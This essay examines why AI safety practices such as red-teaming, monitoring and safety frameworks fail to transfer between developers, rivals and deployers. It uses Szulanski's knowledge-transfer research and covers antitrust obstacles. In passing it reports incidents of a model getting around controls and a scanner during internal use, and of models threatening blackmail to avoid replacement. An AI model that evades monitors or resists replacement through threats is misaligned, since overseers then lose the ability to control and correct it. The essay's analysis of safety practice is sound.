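# Why safety practices fail to transfer between AI developers and deployers

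## What it means to transfer a safety practice

A safety practice is a routine that several people carry out repeatedly to reduce harm from an AI system. In red-teaming, one of the best-known examples, a group tries to make a system misbehave so that someone can repair its weak points before outsiders find them. The method began in the armed forces and spread to computer security and business before AI companies took it up. Its users now include developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use a model in a product or in their own work, usually without having trained it.

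A practice that works in one organisation often fails to take hold in another, even when both want it to. Much of the research on this problem predates today's AI companies. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied how companies move their best working methods between their own units, and it supplies the basic terms. The source is the organisation that already has the practice, the recipient is the one trying to adopt it, and a transfer is the re-creation of the working practice in the recipient. Szulanski distinguished transfer from diffusion, the gradual spread of something through a whole industry, because the outcome of a transfer depends on who the two parties are. Red-teaming can spread to most AI developers, for example, without a particular hospital being able to build a red team that finds problems.

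### What the recipient has to rebuild

Szulanski defines a practice as an organisation's routine use of knowledge. Part of that knowledge is often tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words. It depends partly on individual skill and partly on how colleagues work together. The recipient has to use its own staff and equipment to reproduce these relationships.

Transferring red-teaming takes more than copying its steps. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it, and describes a four-step workflow: guess what could go wrong, design ways to provoke it, run the attacks, and propose remedies. These steps are easy to copy but depend on a good deal else, starting with people who can carry them out. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative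 AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of its operations. By contrast, one red team in Ren and colleagues' study consisted of four part-time interns. In another of their cases, a government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system.

Interns can follow a list of red-teaming steps, but the first step requires judging which harms are plausible for a particular product and its users. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that human judgement and subject experts remain essential. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of questions and score the answers. A recipient that downloads a benchmark still needs people who can identify harms that nobody has written a question for yet.

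Tools are the easiest part of a safety practice to transfer. Microsoft gives away PyRIT, a program that automates some red-teaming, and its own red team treats it as an aid to human testers. But testers don't always rely on the tools available to them. Of the 15 red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' main sample, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on existing tools, which interviewees called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Those interviews predate the models of 2026, so the criticism may be out of date.

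Authority to delay a release is much harder to copy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, then unreleased, had met the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in the company's safety policy. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters story, the model needed extra safeguards before launch, and an OpenAI vice president accepted that these might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. The evidence came from tests of the model's abilities, which are not quite red-teaming, but a red team's results also need to be able to delay a release. OpenAI's test results could do so because the company had settled beforehand who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group can only recommend safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and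 a board committee oversees them.

One red team in Ren and colleagues' study broke into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product and paused the sensors linked to the AI. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defending team had no way to fix the flaw.

A recipient also needs a way to fix the problems it finds. Microsoft's red team only finds risks. Product teams fix them, and then the process repeats. A recipient that hires red-teamers without giving anyone the job of acting on their reports has copied half the practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes the other half as tracking each issue, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix has not caused a new problem. The paper argues that without these steps, red-teaming is merely "performative". OpenAI has described taking similar steps after a long-running model found ways around its controls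 during internal use. The company paused that use, turned the incidents into tests and rebuilt the safeguards.

### Tools, documents and promises

People often say they have shared a practice when they have shared only an artifact, such as a program or a written procedure. *Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) uses a failed software implementation to show that designing an artifact does not produce the pattern of action its designers hope for. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* describes automated red-teaming in which an internal team constantly attacks the company's Gemini model. The attack software is only part of that practice, which also includes the team that keeps running it and the colleagues who act on what it finds.

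Documents have a different limit, which is that they can leave out some of a developer's practices. OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as an account of how the company's practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but the announcement also mentioned internal practices that go beyond those requirements. A rival who studies the framework learns about only part of what OpenAI does and can't tell how large that part is. Documents are also sometimes written after the work has begun. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, while the company was still writing a framework to codify them.

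A commitment is even weaker evidence that a safety practice has transferred. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* mentions 16 leading labs that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a global summit, but a signature doesn't show that a lab has a functioning red team.

### Other practices that developers use

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. In safety training, which comes afterwards, staff use examples and feedback to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and resist users' attempts to trick it. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if misused, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen users' messages and the model's replies and block whatever looks harmful.

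Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble, often with another model. In one of the incidents that led to OpenAI's pause, the model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it was taking steps to get around a scanner.

A system card is a developer's published report on a model, including its safety test results. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at set danger levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one example. Google (2026) lists its own framework under policies and testing as a separate item. This separation is sensible because system cards and frameworks are documents, while the practice is the recurring work behind them, including running the tests, arguing over the results and holding a model back when the policy requires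 it.

### Between rivals and along the supply chain

Safety practices can pass from one developer to another, usually a rival, or from a developer to a deployer, such as a bank or hospital that builds on the developer's model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines deployers as organisations that serve models or AI applications to end users. This definition is a little narrow, because a firm that uses a model only for its own work faces much the same task.

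Both routes cross the boundary between companies, whereas Szulanski studied transfers within firms. He noted that internal transfers face fewer confidentiality and legal obstacles, so his account probably leaves out some of the difficulty of transferring practices in AI.

The two routes are also likely to have different obstacles. Rival developers both employ people who can train and test large models, so a developer will often understand a rival's practice if it sees it, but it may have trouble finding anyone willing to show it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used interviews with 22 practitioners partly because companies often red-team in confidential settings that researchers cannot enter. OpenAI has promised to work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards, though a standard is also a document.

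A developer has less to lose by explaining its safety practices to a customer than to a competitor, and the customer's accidents may embarrass the developer too. But the customer may have no staff who have red-teamed a model, and it usually can't redo the safety training. This contrast is an inference from the parties' positions, and nobody has measured it.

Developers and deployers are not always separate organisations. Developers also deploy their own models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes bringing in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to evaluate its models and safeguards from within. Assessors who see one developer's routines this closely could in principle carry know-how to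 another, although that is not their task, and the arrangement includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### Four stages of a transfer

Szulanski (2000), in *The Process of Knowledge Transfer*, objected to models that treat a transfer as a single, costless, instantaneous act. His 1996 study had already divided the process into initiation, implementation, ramp-up and integration. An insurer would need such a transfer if it built a customer chatbot on a developer's model and wanted to red-team it as the developer would.

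Initiation covers everything up to the decision to go ahead with the transfer. The insurer has to notice a need, discover that someone knows how to meet it, and judge whether it could do the same. This often takes months. A typical failure is that the insurer never notices the need. Its managers know that the developer red-teamed the model and assume that this testing covers the chatbot, though nobody has tried to make the chatbot misstate a policy or reveal another customer's claim.

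Implementation begins with the decision to transfer the practice. The two sides share staff time, documents and tools, form working ties, and often adapt the practice to the recipient's needs. The usual problem at this stage is a gap in communication. For example, the developer sends a set of attack prompts and a guide, but doesn't explain in the guide that the prompts are only a starting point. The insurer's staff therefore run every prompt, record the answers and consider the job done.

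Ramp-up starts on the first day of use. Recipients tend to use new knowledge badly at first and have a fairly short time to fix unexpected problems. In red-teaming, the unexpected problem may be that the practice succeeds and finds a serious flaw in a finished product. Ren and colleagues counted 11 cases in which red-teaming began only after the software was built and four in which it began just before release. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Motivated recipients also sometimes make ramp-up harder by refusing outside help and making unnecessary changes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Szulanski's research.

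Ren and colleagues did not follow any practice from source to recipient, and they interviewed only a few people, most of them young. Their cases show that red teams face these pressures, but not how often transfers fail at this point.

Integration begins once the results are satisfactory. People stop thinking of the practice as new, and it becomes routine. The typical failure at this stage is dropping the practice and returning to the old way, and Szulanski warned that early difficulties can become an excuse for doing so. At the insurer, managers move the red-teamers to other work after the launch, and the next three updates go out untested.

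### What counts as failure

A transfer can fail because nobody attempts it, because the recipient tries the practice and abandons it, or because the recipient keeps the practice in name only. The third failure is harder to recognise than the other two. Szulanski listed "feigned acceptance" among the responses of unwilling recipients, and organisational researchers call the resulting gap between formal policy and daily work "decoupling". An outside expert who red-teamed a government chatbot told Ren and colleagues that he received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any of them. This was called red-teaming, but it could only detect terms already on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company was more direct about the motive, saying the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because that was enough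 to escape the regulator's attention.

A recipient has not failed if it examines a practice and decides, for good reasons, that it does not fit. A recipient whose version differs from the original has not failed either, since Szulanski counted partial replication as transfer. Red-teaming should count as transferred if the testers still find problems that nobody listed in advance and those findings change what the organisation releases. Outsiders can rarely check either condition. Somebody may notice when a company disbands its red team, but a red team that exists in name only keeps producing reports, and researchers who survey companies on whether they red-team will count it as a success.

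## Which obstacles mattered most when transfers were measured

Szulanski measured motives alongside other obstacles in transfers between units of the same company, and concluded that organisations mostly fail because they do not know how to transfer a practice, not because they do not want to. Managers usually blame motives, such as jealousy between divisions, missing incentives, or a reluctance to accept knowledge from outside (the "not invented here" attitude). If Szulanski's conclusion also holds for AI companies, training and closer contact will do more for safety practices than incentives will. But rival developers have reasons to hold back that units of the same company lack.

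### How Szulanski measured difficulty

More than 60 companies expressed interest in the study, and eight reached its main phase, among them Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. Szulanski wanted companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices, were already trying to, and treated it as a priority. He asked each company for transfers of important work between units of equal standing, preferably transfers that had run into difficulty, and he excluded anything one person could do alone. The final set contained 122 transfers of 38 practices, ranging from software development procedures to a scheme in which staff appraise their managers.

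He sent three questionnaires for each transfer, one each to the source, the recipient and a third party. He got 271 back (61 per cent), of which 110 came from sources, 101 from recipients and 60 from third parties. Asking all three was sensible because a source and a recipient may remember the same training sessions differently.

Stickiness is the difficulty of moving knowledge from a source to a recipient, and earlier researchers had measured it by cost. Szulanski objected that companies almost never know what a transfer would have cost without difficulty, so researchers can't tell how much of the actual cost reflects difficulty. He also objected that cost hides differences between problems. Staff may solve one problem by following a routine but have to take another, equally costly one to senior managers for an unplanned solution.

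He therefore measured "eventfulness", the extent to which problems forced people to improvise. Eventfulness has a natural zero, because nothing notable happens in an easy transfer. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "Yes!" to "No!". Some statements were about trained staff leaving and their replacements having to learn in a hurry, or about temporary workarounds becoming habits. The answers gave a difficulty score for each of the four stages of a transfer and a fifth score for the outcome, which covered delays, overspending and the recipient's satisfaction.

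Low eventfulness is poor evidence that a safety practice works for the organization that receives it. If an insurer merely runs through a developer's attack prompts, the transfer of red-teaming is almost uneventful but nearly worthless. In *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits*, Haas and Hansen (2007) observed that studies like Szulanski's usually measure how much knowledge moves or how hard it is to move, and often leave out what it does for the recipient's work. They studied 182 sales teams in a consulting firm and found that sharing documents saved time but did not improve the quality of the work, while personal advice improved quality but saved no time.

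### Nine obstacles and their weights

Szulanski measured nine possible obstacles, including a recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, its lack of retentive capacity, and causal ambiguity. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, and retentive capacity is the ability to keep a new practice in routine use. Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which parts of a practice produce its results and how they interact.

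| Obstacle | Example of what respondents judged | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | Whether the recipient had the skills to carry out the practice | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | Whether people knew why an action led to a result | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | Whether the two units found it easy to communicate | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | Whether the recipient saw benefit in assigning staff full time | 0.18 |
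| Barren organisational context | Whether units lost status by revealing unsolved problems | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | Whether the company had solid proof that the practice helped | 0.09 |
| Source not seen as reliable | Whether the source had a hidden agenda | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | Whether the source saw benefit in lending skilled staff | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | Whether the recipient regularly retrained its staff | −0.25 |

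The weights come from canonical correlation. Ordinary regression predicts one outcome, but Szulanski had five difficulty scores to relate to nine obstacle scores. This method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, giving each questionnaire one total for difficulty (a₁y₁ + … + a₅y₅) and one for obstacles (b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉). A computer finds the weights that make the two totals rise and fall together as closely as possible. Because the scores share a scale, an obstacle with a larger weight contributes more to the total.

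The two totals had a correlation of 0.87. This slightly overstates how well the model fits, because the computer chose the weights to make the correlation as high as possible. By a more cautious measure, the nine obstacles accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the five difficulty scores.

Absorptive capacity had clearly the largest weight (0.54 in Szulanski's text, 0.53 in his diagram), followed by causal ambiguity and an arduous (laborious and distant) relationship. He classed all three as knowledge barriers, counting the relationship as one because recipients get knowledge through it when they need it. The two motivation scores had much smaller weights. He concluded that companies relying on incentives alone were misdirecting their effort, and that they might do better to build up their units' ability to learn, bring units closer together, and understand their own practices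 well enough to explain them.

The negative weight for retentive capacity is odd because, taken at face value, it means that recipients that were better at keeping a practice going had more trouble with the transfer. Respondents described each transfer between four and eight months after the recipient first used the practice. Szulanski suggested that, at this early stage, a strong ability to maintain routines partly reflects how well the recipient maintains its old ones, which it now has to unlearn. A bank with a well-drilled software security team might have this problem if the team kept testing an AI model as though it were ordinary software. The explanation is plausible, but he arrived at it after seeing the result. A weight can also turn negative simply because one obstacle overlaps with others in the analysis.

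### How much weight the weights can bear

The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, mostly because respondents had skipped questions about the outcome. Szulanski ran it again without the outcome score, which raised the number to 142. The correlation barely changed, at 0.84, and the same three obstacles had the largest weights, in the same order. The smaller weights changed, and he accepted that the sample might be too small to estimate any but the largest three reliably. The method also doesn't test whether an individual weight differs from zero, so the gap between 0.05 for the source's motivation and 0.18 for the recipient's is weak evidence of a real difference. The questionnaires are also not fully independent, because up to three describe the same transfer.

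Some of the questions used to measure difficulty also overlap with those used to measure the obstacles. One difficulty question was whether the recipient knew what to ask the source, which sounds much like absorptive capacity. Another was whether the source could easily point to the key components of the practice, which is close to causal ambiguity. Part of the strong correlation may therefore come from asking nearly the same thing twice. The same overlap affects motives, since a source's reluctance to share crucial knowledge was one of the signs of difficulty in the first stage.

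The arduous relationship is a bigger problem for the claim that knowledge matters more than motives. Szulanski measured it with three questions, one about ease of communication and two about whether each side actively sought to collaborate, accepted it, preferred to avoid it, or did it only when it had no choice. Those two questions are largely about willingness. If the relationship counts partly as a motive, the knowledge barriers lead by less, though absorptive capacity and causal ambiguity still have larger weights than either motivation score.

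A survey of this kind also can't show what caused what. Respondents answered months into the new practice, when they already knew how the transfer had gone, so they may have judged a recipient competent because its transfer went well. Transfers can also build competence. *Knowledge transfer as a dynamic capability* (2025) pooled 28 studies and found that knowledge transfer and absorptive capacity are correlated, but it treated absorptive capacity as a result of transfer.

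The sample may leave out the transfers that matter most, because it includes only those that reached the first day of use. Szulanski acknowledged that abandoned transfers "remained elusive". Their absence probably hides the effect of motives more than the effect of skill. An unskilled recipient can still reach the first day and appear in the survey with a high difficulty score, but if the source refuses to help, there is no transfer to survey.

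### What later studies added

In a later meta-analysis, *Factors of stickiness in transfers of know-how between MNC units*, Montazemi, Pittaway and colleagues (2012) combined 31 data sets covering 10,432 cases of know-how moving between units of multinational companies. Social ties between the units and a shared vision each had an effect of 0.31 on whether the recipient used the know-how. Trust had an effect of 0.25 and absorptive capacity 0.23, and the four together explained 30 per cent of the variation in use. These figures are not directly comparable with Szulanski's, because he measured difficulty rather than use. But absorptive capacity does not stand out as it did in his study, and the relationship between the units looks at least as important.

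A good relationship does not make up for missing knowledge, though. Montazemi and colleagues describe a multinational that tried to spread know-how about computer-based control of hydropower. Its managers formed teams across units and worked to build trust, but the transfer still ran into problems because the receiving units knew too little to absorb the know-how.

Montazemi and colleagues also meant to test pay as a motivation but found too little data. One study they cite found no significant effect from tying a unit manager's pay to wider results, while another found that source units shared more when their managers' pay depended on the performance of the whole multinational. The second result makes sense, because a manager paid this way gains when another unit does well. A developer seldom gains in the same way from a rival's success, although it may gain if the rival avoids an accident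 that would damage the whole industry's reputation.

*Meta-analytic comparison on the influencing factors of knowledge transfer* combined 69 studies from different cultures and found effects for ambiguous knowledge, strong ties, trust and shared ways of thinking. This broadly supports Szulanski's findings on causal ambiguity and relationships. *Inter- and Intra-organizational knowledge transfer* (Van Wijk, Jansen and Lyles, 2008) pooled transfers within and between organisations and found that the setting changed how strongly the factors it studied were related to transfer. The relative importance Szulanski gave each obstacle may therefore not hold between separate companies. Motivation also remains part of the theory. Linda Argote, whose review of the field is described in Carnegie Mellon University's *New Framework Predicts Success of Knowledge Transfer in Organizations* (2023), argues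 that both sides need an opportunity to transfer knowledge, the motivation to do it and a suitable method.

The timing of the method matters too. Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen (2016), in *Overcoming stickiness*, examined 2,711 uses of transfer methods in 116 transfers of 37 practices. Some methods, such as working side by side, let people pass on know-how they have not put into words. Using more of these methods before the decision to go ahead made a transfer easier when causal ambiguity was high, but harder when the relationship was arduous.

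Two rival developers could easily distrust each other and also not fully understand why a monitoring routine catches what it catches. The poor understanding favours early meetings between their engineers, but the distrust may make those meetings harmful, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. The 2016 study is also less independent of the original than its date suggests. Like the original, it covers eight companies, with almost the same number of transfers and practices, so it probably draws on the same survey. Jensen and Szulanski likely used that survey too in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, where they analysed 122 transfers and found that adapting a practice made it harder to move.

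### From units of one company to rival developers

Szulanski argued that his findings should apply broadly because he had chosen companies and practices on general theoretical grounds. But one of those grounds was that the companies strongly wanted to transfer practices. A factor that hardly varies within a sample can't explain much of the variation in outcomes, however powerful it is elsewhere. For example, a study of professional basketball players might find that height has little to do with scoring, since nearly all of them are tall.

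Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is linear, the correlation in the sample is ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²), where r is the correlation in the whole population and u is the spread of the cause in the sample divided by its spread in the population. Suppose, for illustration, that a source's willingness has a correlation of 0.5 with the success of transfers across all kinds of organisation, and that the spread of willingness among keen companies is only 0.3 times its spread across all organisations. A researcher who studied only those companies would find a correlation of about 0.17 and might conclude that willingness matters little.

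Motives must have varied to some extent in Szulanski's sample, since he asked for transfers that had been difficult, and a company can be keen on transfers while its units quarrel. But the variation was limited because the units had the same owner, and usually somebody above both of them could order the transfer to go ahead. No unit stood to lose its customers to the one it was teaching. None of this resembles two AI developers competing to release the better model, so the sample can't show that motives matter little between them.

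The ranking of knowledge above motives therefore doesn't apply to rivals, and neither does the very small weight on the source's motivation. The advice to put learning ahead of incentives doesn't apply either, at least until someone has established that the source is willing to share. The weight of 0.10 for organisational context may also be too low. Because the study covered only eight companies, many of the transfers shared the same policies and culture, and none needed approval from another company's lawyers.

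Other conclusions apply well to AI developers and deployers. One is that wanting to transfer a practice is not enough. Szulanski's choice of companies strengthens this conclusion, because they wanted to transfer their practices and still struggled. The same applies to a developer and a deployer who both sincerely want the deployer to red-team its own product. Absorptive capacity should also matter for deployers, whose abilities probably differ more than those of units within one company. A large bank may have a long-established security team, while a small clinic may have nobody who has ever tested a model.

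Absorptive capacity probably explains less between the leading developers, again because of restriction of range. Their staff have similar skills, so skill will seldom decide which transfers succeed, even though every transfer requires it. Causal ambiguity probably remains an obstacle for both rivals and deployers, because a practice that its own users don't fully understand is hard to explain to anyone. A distant relationship should matter at least as much between companies as within one, because later studies consistently found that ties and trust help.

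A developer's willingness to help its deployers is harder to match to Szulanski's results, because his questions about the source's motivation covered much more than goodwill. He asked whether the source saw benefit in documenting the practice, training the recipient's staff, helping with unexpected problems and lending skilled people. A developer with thousands of business customers can write one guide for all of them, but it can't lend each of them a red-teamer and may not want to lend one to any of them.

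## Why rival developers hold safety knowledge back, and why they share it

Lending skilled staff to a customer costs a developer money, but if it lends them to a rival it could lose its lead, because the engineers who best understand a safety practice often know a lot about the next model too. A transfer between competitors can't begin until somebody at the developer that has the knowledge agrees to share it, and that person may have several reasons to refuse. Each reason needs its own remedy. Clearer antitrust rules, for example, won't help if the engineers are too busy to explain what they do.

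### What a developer risks by sharing

Safety work often makes a product better. A filter that stops dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones annoys fewer customers, so a company that publishes its design gives away something it could have sold. Training methods can also improve both safety and the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A developer with a similar new method can't easily tell whether publishing it would make rivals safer or just help them build powerful models faster.

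Publishing safety problems also attracts bad publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test with a fictional scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Many of the resulting headlines were about Claude. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) that rivals' models also resorted to blackmail. Those rivals had avoided the earlier headlines because they had not published such a test, whether or not they had run one.

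Lack of staff time may explain most of what stays private. To explain a method to outsiders, the people who know it best have to remove confidential details, repeat experiments on models they are free to discuss, and get approval from managers and lawyers. Much safety work also consists of small improvements that few outsiders would read about. A team with a release in three weeks will usually put off sharing a method, and the method may be out of date by the time the team is free.

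Some details would help attackers. A list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards is useful to the engineers who repair those safeguards and equally useful to anyone who wants instructions for a weapon. This is a good reason not to publish the list, but a weak reason to keep it from a rival's security team, which could receive it in confidence. Sharing privately also weakens some of the other reasons for holding back, because it avoids the headlines and some of the writing. It doesn't protect a commercial lead, however, and it worries antitrust lawyers more than a public paper does.

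### How much safety research stays private

Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety research they withhold. The evidence is mostly testimony, some of it anonymous.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* that many people there worked on safety, that much of their work went unpublished, and that the company should release more of it. He had worked on a coding product, so this is an informed colleague's impression, not a count.

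The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the laboratory had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse or less safe than a rival's. Several sources described a specific rule, which is stronger evidence than one person's recollection. But the rule covered generative AI research in general, and the report did not show how much safety work it delayed.

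Other accounts are anecdotal and conflicting. They come from informal conversations with unnamed current and former employees between 2023 and 2025. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, particularly for papers that raised a problem without offering a solution. A former member of the company's alignment team recalled being mostly free to publish. Two researchers at Anthropic said that staff there were also generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

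We can be fairly confident that a good deal of safety work stays inside the companies and that competition has affected what at least one of them releases. Nobody has shown how much of the unpublished work they hold back for competitive advantage and how much they never wrote up. The accounts predate the models of 2026, and the companies may now share more or less than they did then.

Unpublished knowledge still gets out when people change employers or talk to friends at other laboratories. The former alignment researcher at OpenAI said that breakthroughs tended to spread informally. This probably helps developers with offices in San Francisco more than those in Beijing. It also works better for ideas that can be explained in a conversation than for practices that can't, such as running a red team or a monitoring routine.

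### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, and researchers have studied it more directly. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of these companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The companies rarely share these records, even though sharing could make every company's cars safer by letting each company prepare its cars for hazards that only another's have encountered.

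The interviews pointed to two obstacles that earlier research had missed. One is that sharing data also gives away some of the company's hard-won expertise. Engineers have to decide which events matter and then clean and label the recordings, which is expensive, and the finished collection can reveal which situations the company finds difficult and how it thinks about them. Internal politics made sharing difficult even between teams in the same company.

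The other obstacle was that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as private knowledge that gave their company an edge, rather than as public knowledge for the common good. This seems natural in their industry, where passengers will pay for a safe car. It is also a little perverse, because the more customers value safety, the more a company gains by keeping its methods to itself.

Twelve interviews can show that an obstacle exists, but not how often it decides the outcome. The interviewees also described their own beliefs, and their employers' decisions may have depended more on lawyers. Still, the finding about politics between teams suggests that a source's motives can matter even within one company, at least when transfer is a lower priority than it was at the companies Szulanski studied.

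AI developers' collections of attack prompts and records of model misbehaviour resemble crash data in most of these respects. They take skilled people months to build, and they reveal what the owner worries about. Sandhaus and colleagues suggested sorting safety knowledge into public and private parts, building tools that make the public part easier to share, and paying companies for some of the cost of preparing it. A developer could divide its knowledge the same way, for example by releasing descriptions of how its agents have failed while keeping private the training data it used to correct them. There is no agreement yet on which AI safety knowledge should be public, and a developer that decides alone has an incentive to keep too much private.

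### Which exchanges antitrust law makes risky

Antitrust law exists to preserve competition, so agreements between competitors are suspect. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

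Exchanging information can be unlawful if it helps rivals compete less hard. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, treats information as safer to exchange if it is routine rather than strategic, old rather than current, and pooled and anonymous rather than tied to one company. The table uses these three factors, along with Felstead's view of joint pauses, to rank the risk of exchanges that AI developers might want. The ranking is an inference, and the details of a real agreement could change it.

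| What rivals might exchange | Likely risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack prompts that worked on models now withdrawn | Low | Old and technical |
| Counts of safety incidents across the industry, without company names | Low | Pooled and anonymous |
| A detailed account of one company's recent near miss | Moderate | Current and tied to one company, though seldom about prices or plans |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Higher | Reveal how strong a rival's next product is and when it may appear |
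| An agreement to pause development | Highest | Limits what the companies produce |

Most safety practices belong near the top of the table. A developer can explain how its red team chooses targets, or who may delay a release, without discussing prices or launch dates. This is harder when the explanation needs a current example, because the most instructive examples usually involve a model that is not yet on sale.

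A joint pause raises a harder antitrust problem. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its model would notify the others, and all of them would stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful form of cooperation, but it also looks like an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust offence. A good motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors claim that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agree to slow down would probably have to make that claim, while those that only share a testing method would not.

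Felstead expects that most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge. Companies may avoid it anyway, because a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not collaborating more. The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm.

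The testimony about lawyers is anecdotal, like most of the evidence on unpublished research, and it comes from people with a motive to offer it, since blaming lawyers sounds more respectable than admitting that a company wants to keep its methods private. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025. But the reason may equally be that neither company wanted to show a competitor its next product.

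### The waiver request and the subscriber lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported the idea. Amodei had also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. OpenAI disagreed that one was needed. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and pointed to airlines as an industry where competitors help each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

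Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs were attacking statements about the pace of development, not an exchange of safety methods, so even if they won, the judgment might have little bearing on red-teaming. But a cautious company lawyer will notice that public statements alone were enough to prompt a lawsuit.

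Congress could remove much of the uncertainty. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September it had become part of an annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source in the same Claims Journal article. The proposal has precedents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Felstead notes that the latter act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a pause unless Congress amended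 it.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who addressed a formal antitrust exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several preferred existing tools, such as the business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a company how it regards a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance.

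The panel is weaker evidence than the word "most" suggests. The Chamber, which represents businesses, chose the experts and did not say how many there were. It also asked specifically about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which is the riskiest form of cooperation. An expert could reject an exemption for that and still support one for sharing incident reports, which is closer to what Banks and Schiff proposed.

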